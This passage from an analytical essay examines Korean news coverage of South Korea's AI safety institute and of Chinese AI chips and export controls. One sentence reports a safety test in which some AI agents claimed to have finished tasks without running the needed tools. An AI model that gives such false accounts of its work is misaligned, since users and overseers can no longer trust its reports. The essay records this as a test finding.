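The distinction between safety and security mattered more the next day, when the science ministry announced an agreement with Anthropic that covers both. This time the ministry is the signatory. The institute handles safety, which includes evaluating models and "red-teaming" AI agents, or deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. The security part involves finding vulnerabilities in finance and other sectors and sharing information on cyberattacks. ZDNet Korea traced the agreement to a February meeting in India between the deputy prime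 minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It is unclear how Yonhap covered the agreement.

ZDNet Korea's own reports on the two agreements were no more critical than Yonhap's. Each quoted a single ministry official and no outsider.

### Unpublished results and six evaluators

ZDNet Korea went further on 19 June, when its reporter Lee Na-yeon wrote that the institute had kept the results of its model evaluations unpublished since it opened and would now start to release them. In May the institute had published a list of 42 models tested between January 2025 and April 2026, with little beyond their names and what the tests covered. The main exception was Kakao's model Kanana, which the institute had evaluated with an industry standards body.

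The first detailed report had appeared on 15 June, two days before the OpenAI agreement. It described tests by the South Korean and Singaporean institutes of whether AI agents leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Agents that did their tasks well were not reliably careful with data, and some claimed to have finished a job without running the necessary tools. The report calls the models A, B and C, so readers cannot tell which company made each one.

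Kim promised to publish nearly everything from then on, unless the company concerned refuses. That exception is large, because a company with a poor score has an obvious reason to refuse. People in the industry suspected that the institute had held results back partly because they would expose the gap between foreign models and those of a government-backed Korean programme.

The Assembly also scrutinised the institute. On 28 September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party lawmaker, released figures obtained from the science ministry and the institute. The institute's evaluation office had seven people, one of whom dealt with law and standards, leaving six to test models. They had five GPU servers, two of them rented. Lee's office doubted that this was enough to test the largest models properly. The figures below are from Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, another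 ZDNet Korea report.

| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget, billion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | – | 8.9 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | about 23.2 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, later about 200 | over 80 |
| Britain | about 200, over 100 of them technical | – | about 121.6 |

Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) compares Britain's 200 AI safety staff with South Korea's six in its headline. This exaggerates the gap, because the 200 are the staff of a whole institute and the six are only part of one office. Comparing six with more than 100 is fairer, and that is still a serious gap. The six evaluators also don't show that the South Korean institute missed its 2024 target of 30 staff, because that target covered the whole institute.

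Lee wanted to amend the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent, with control over its own budget and hiring. The argument was that a unit inside ETRI struggles to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently. The Asia Business Daily had raised the staffing problem the day the institute opened.

It is not clear whether Yonhap covered either story. A general search for its reports on the institute did not find one about the unpublished results, and a search for the six evaluators found no Yonhap text, but neither search is conclusive. The staffing story would have been easy for Yonhap to cover, since it has reporters at the Assembly, and Edaily and ZDNet Korea ran the story within about four hours of each other using the same lawmaker's figures. Credited copies of Yonhap's reports on the opening and the OpenAI agreement are available in English. A foreign reader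 who relied on them would know what the institute had promised but not how few people it had to do the work.

In an interview with ZDNet Korea in November 2026, Kim again said that the institute does not approve or stop the release of AI models. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide. Kim also described a limit that was absent from the opening-day reports. Companies do not let the institute in just because it wants to test something. Five months after the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, Kim said the institute still had to secure access to new models before their release, through diplomacy and changes to the rules.

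## Reports on Chinese AI and chips

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, supply the fast memory that AI processors need, so new Chinese models and chips are business news in South Korea. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, The Korea Times' *Is China's DeepSeek blessing or curse for Korean chipmakers?* (2025) quoted experts who expected more uncertainty for both companies but continued strong demand for AI memory.

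American policy is another reason to follow Chinese AI and chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and a business official quoted in Asia Business Daily's *The Rise of DeepSeek* thought it highly likely that the US government would press South Korea to adopt similar restrictions. South Korean AI firms also compete with Chinese ones, and the country's data centres run largely on chips from the American company Nvidia.

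Searches found three Yonhap reports on Chinese AI and chips: a dispatch from a Shanghai trade fair, a stock-market report, and a story, cited by another outlet, about government devices.

### The Shanghai dispatch of 17 July 2026

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, first showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD publicly on 17 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The machine is a "supernode", a large group of AI chips connected fast enough to work as one computer. Financial News had an expanded version (종합) of Yonhap's report online by 5:39 that afternoon, with a Shanghai dateline and the byline of correspondent Cha Byeong-seop (차병섭).

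Cha reported first-hand, talking to company staff at the stands, and the pictures of the exhibits are credited to Yonhap. The article also draws on Chinese media and a Chinese brokerage. Cha attributes claims carefully, even in the first sentence, where the Atlas 950 is "introduced as" the industry's largest system, so Yonhap doesn't make that claim itself.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the same exhibits. Its *중 상하이 WAIC, 1천100여 개 기업 집결...AI가 바꾸는 산업의 미래* (2026) described Huawei's machine, and its *2026 WAIC, AI 신제품 300여 종 첫 공개...산업 고도화 '한눈에'* (2026) also covered a rival system from the computer maker Sugon. Xinhua is not a neutral judge of Chinese technology, but it is a second source for what was on display.

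| In Yonhap's dispatch | Basis | Xinhua's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei exhibited the Atlas 950, and other firms gave much of their stands to computing systems | Cha's observation | Agree on the Atlas 950 |
| The exhibit had 16 cabinets of 64 chips, or 1,024 in all | Huawei employee | Same total, plus four cabinets for the connections |
| Eight such units can form one system of 8,192 chips | Huawei employee | – |
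| The Atlas 950 has 6.7 times the computing power and 15 times the memory of Nvidia's coming NVL144 | Huawei | – |
| Sugon's cluster can have up to 100,000 chips | No source given | Same figure |
| A chip by Dongfang Suanxin, made with an older 14-nanometre process, is about as energy-efficient as a 4-nanometre one | Company employee | – |
| ZTE's supernode packs computing power more densely than Huawei's | ZTE employee | – |

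Cha's main point in the dispatch was that China can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and Cha presented this as China's plan for coping with American sanctions. In support, Cha cited earlier comments by Xu Zhijun, Huawei's vice-chairman, who admitted that Huawei trailed Nvidia on single chips and would not catch up soon, but was confident about supernodes and clusters. The Chinese business outlet Yicai also argued that AI companies increasingly need computers to run finished models, not only to train new ones, and that the efficiency of the whole system matters more for this work than the speed of any one chip.

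Going by Huawei's own figures, each of its chips has roughly an eighth of the computing power of one Nvidia processor. The 144 in NVL144 is the number of Nvidia processors, so the full Atlas 950 has about 57 times as many chips but only 6.7 times the computing power. The machine in the hall was an eighth of the full system. If computing power rises in line with the number of chips, it had about 84 per cent of the power of a single NVL144. Yonhap printed the figures needed for this calculation but didn't do it, so a reader could easily think the machine Cha stood in front of was nearly seven times as powerful as Nvidia's product.

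Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agrees that "sufficient performance can be achieved by connecting and using more chips", at least where energy is plentiful, according to Financial News' *Jensen Huang's 'Worst-Case' Scenario Becomes Reality* (2026). Agreement from a rival is some evidence, but Huang also wants to sell chips in China, and his case for that is stronger if export controls look ineffective. Cha gives no figures for the Atlas 950's electricity use or price.

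Better evidence came from companies that had to use Chinese chips. In April 2026 DeepSeek warned that its new V4 model would handle only a limited volume of work until Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes "ship at scale", Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. DeepSeek expected that to happen in the second half of the year. It evidently thought the supernodes would help, but it was still waiting for them, so one machine at a fair in July doesn't settle whether Huawei could make enough.

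Results from older hardware had appeared by December. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), in *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속*, reported that China Telecom had trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 of Huawei's earlier Ascend 910C chips, and that the delivery company Meituan had used 50,000 Chinese chips to train another. The China Telecom figures come from Global Times, a state newspaper, but if they are right, large groups of Chinese chips can do serious training. But in the same article, the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax said a shortage of computing power was the biggest constraint on the company's latest model. Such a shortage makes it hard to follow a strategy that needs eight chips in place of one.

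The dispatch's more excited phrases deserve less weight. The "new leap" in the headline came from unnamed Chinese media. Huatai Securities, a Chinese broker, called 2026 the first year of the Chinese supernode, but a photograph with Chow and Chen's article shows that Huawei had displayed an earlier supernode at the same fair in July 2025. The broker may have meant the first year of wide use.

The newspaper Electronic Times read the fair much as Yicai did. Kim Hyun-min (2026), in *中 AI, '모델 경쟁' 넘어 '시스템 경쟁' 선언…WAIC 2026이 보여준 새 전략*, described a Chinese move from competing on models to competing on systems. Cha had given Korean readers that argument five days earlier, with names and figures for the machines behind it. But Cha's account of Huawei lacks the Korean angle. Cha reports a system with 15 times the memory of Nvidia's but not who makes the memory, which is probably the first thing Samsung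 or SK hynix would want to know.

### DeepSeek and the Seoul market

Yonhap's report of 31 January 2025 is almost the reverse, with plenty about South Korea and little about the technology. The Korea Times' *Seoul shares dip on DeepSeek shock; won at 2-week low* (2025) is a credited copy. The main share index, the KOSPI, fell 0.77 per cent that Friday, and foreign investors sold 1.2 trillion won of shares. The fall was modest because the market split:

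| Company | Business | Change on 31 January |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Memory chips | −9.86% |
| Samsung Electronics | Memory chips, electronics | −2.42% |
| Naver | Web portal, AI | +6.13% |
| Kakao | Messaging, AI | +7.27% |

The Seoul market had been closed from Monday to Thursday for the Lunar New Year. Investors elsewhere had reacted days earlier, when Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, and American shares had already begun to recover. SK hynix's fall therefore reflected several days of news in one session.

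The article is first-hand reporting on the Seoul market, with prices and a quotation from Lee Kyoung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, but it relies on Lee and "some experts" for its information about DeepSeek. It is useful to Korean readers because it shows that cheap Chinese AI looked bad for companies that sell memory but good for those that might build AI services with less hardware.

Yonhap explained the rise in software shares by writing that the DeepSeek shock "indicated" that advanced models may not need massive computing resources. Investors may well have believed this, but Yonhap stated it in its own voice. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the American think tank CSIS, later rejected the stronger claim that DeepSeek had made huge numbers of advanced chips unnecessary. DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million covered only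 the chip time for training one model. An outside firm, SemiAnalysis, put the spending of DeepSeek and its parent company on AI servers at $1.63 billion. CSIS also argued that companies tend to spend their savings from efficiency on training better models, so cheaper AI might not reduce demand for memory chips. Yonhap could not have known all this on the day, but "investors thought" would have been safer wording.

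### Beside Reuters

Searches found no Reuters report on exactly the same event as any of the three Yonhap reports. Reuters' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025) is a profile from 28 January, the same week as Yonhap's market report. It covers Liang's hedge fund, the recent graduates on DeepSeek's staff and the company's aim of building AI that surpasses people at most economically valuable work. The profile describes who caused the market shock, while Yonhap reports its effect on Korean shares.

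Reuters' April 2026 report on DeepSeek's V4 model, carried by BNN Bloomberg as *DeepSeek previews new AI model adapted to run on Huawei chips*, is a closer match for the Shanghai dispatch. The Reuters report covers a product launch and the dispatch covers a trade fair, but both discuss whether Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's.

Reuters used more outside sources. It quoted an analyst at the consultancy Omdia, who called V4 "a big deal for China's AI industry", and analysts at Citi, who thought it too early to pick a winner. It also reported Huang's worry about losing Chinese developers and the White House's accusation, a day before the launch, that China was stealing American AI companies' work. Reuters noted that Huawei said its chips had done only some of V4's training. Cha's account of the Atlas 950 cited Chinese media and a Chinese broker for outside judgments, but no independent engineer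 or foreign analyst who could test the comparison with Nvidia.

Some of that difference is due to resources. Reuters credited three reporters and two contributors, while Yonhap had one correspondent covering a very large hall. Cha also looked at the hardware of several competing companies on one day, which Reuters' report did not do. But Reuters' method was better for the comparison with Nvidia, because an outside analyst could have pointed out how many more chips Huawei needed.

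Searches found no Yonhap text on V4. Financial News ran its own story, based mostly on Chinese media and Huang's interview. Unlike Reuters, it asked whether the Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix would have to change their plans, but its answer was vague.

### Rules and safety

Only one of the three reports is about regulation. Fortune (2025) cited Yonhap for the news that South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their devices over worries about user data. This was Yonhap's original reporting, based on ministry sources, and it told Korean readers what their own government was doing while Italy and Taiwan took similar steps. It covers privacy and security, not whether the model itself could behave dangerously. The other two reports are about industry, markets and rivalry. Three reports that other outlets happened to keep or cite are too few to show how Yonhap divides its attention.

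China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 would have been a good test of Yonhap's coverage because they involve both safety and rivalry. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. China would ban exports of tools that use AI to write and alter malicious code, and restrict AI methods for finding software vulnerabilities. In an explanation published by Xinhua (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry said one aim was to keep AI under human control. In *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Chan (2026) added two details that matter in Seoul. The restrictions could cover models with two trillion parameters or more, and they include some designs for AI and memory chips.

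No Yonhap report on the draft turned up, but other Korean news outlets covered it. Choi Heon-gyu (2026) reported on it from Beijing for the news agency Newspim the next morning, in *中 희토류 이어 기술 수출도 제한, AI 바이오 등 40개 기술 대상*. Edaily followed a day later with *중국, AI 기술 40개 수출통제 추진…하정우 “풀스택 소버린 AI 속도 내야”* (2026), whose headline wrongly describes all 40 technologies as AI. The article led with Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, who argued that the country needs its own AI because using open-source models does not guarantee lasting access to the technology.

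The draft is milder on this point than Ha's warning might suggest. It would exempt technology already public and give new open-source releases near-automatic licences. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also noted that the draft does not cover access to Chinese models through programming interfaces. A Korean company that wanted to install a restricted model on its own servers would be more exposed, since the Chinese supplier would need an export licence. Ha's argument is stronger as a warning about the future, because a government that sets up a licensing system can later make licences harder to get.
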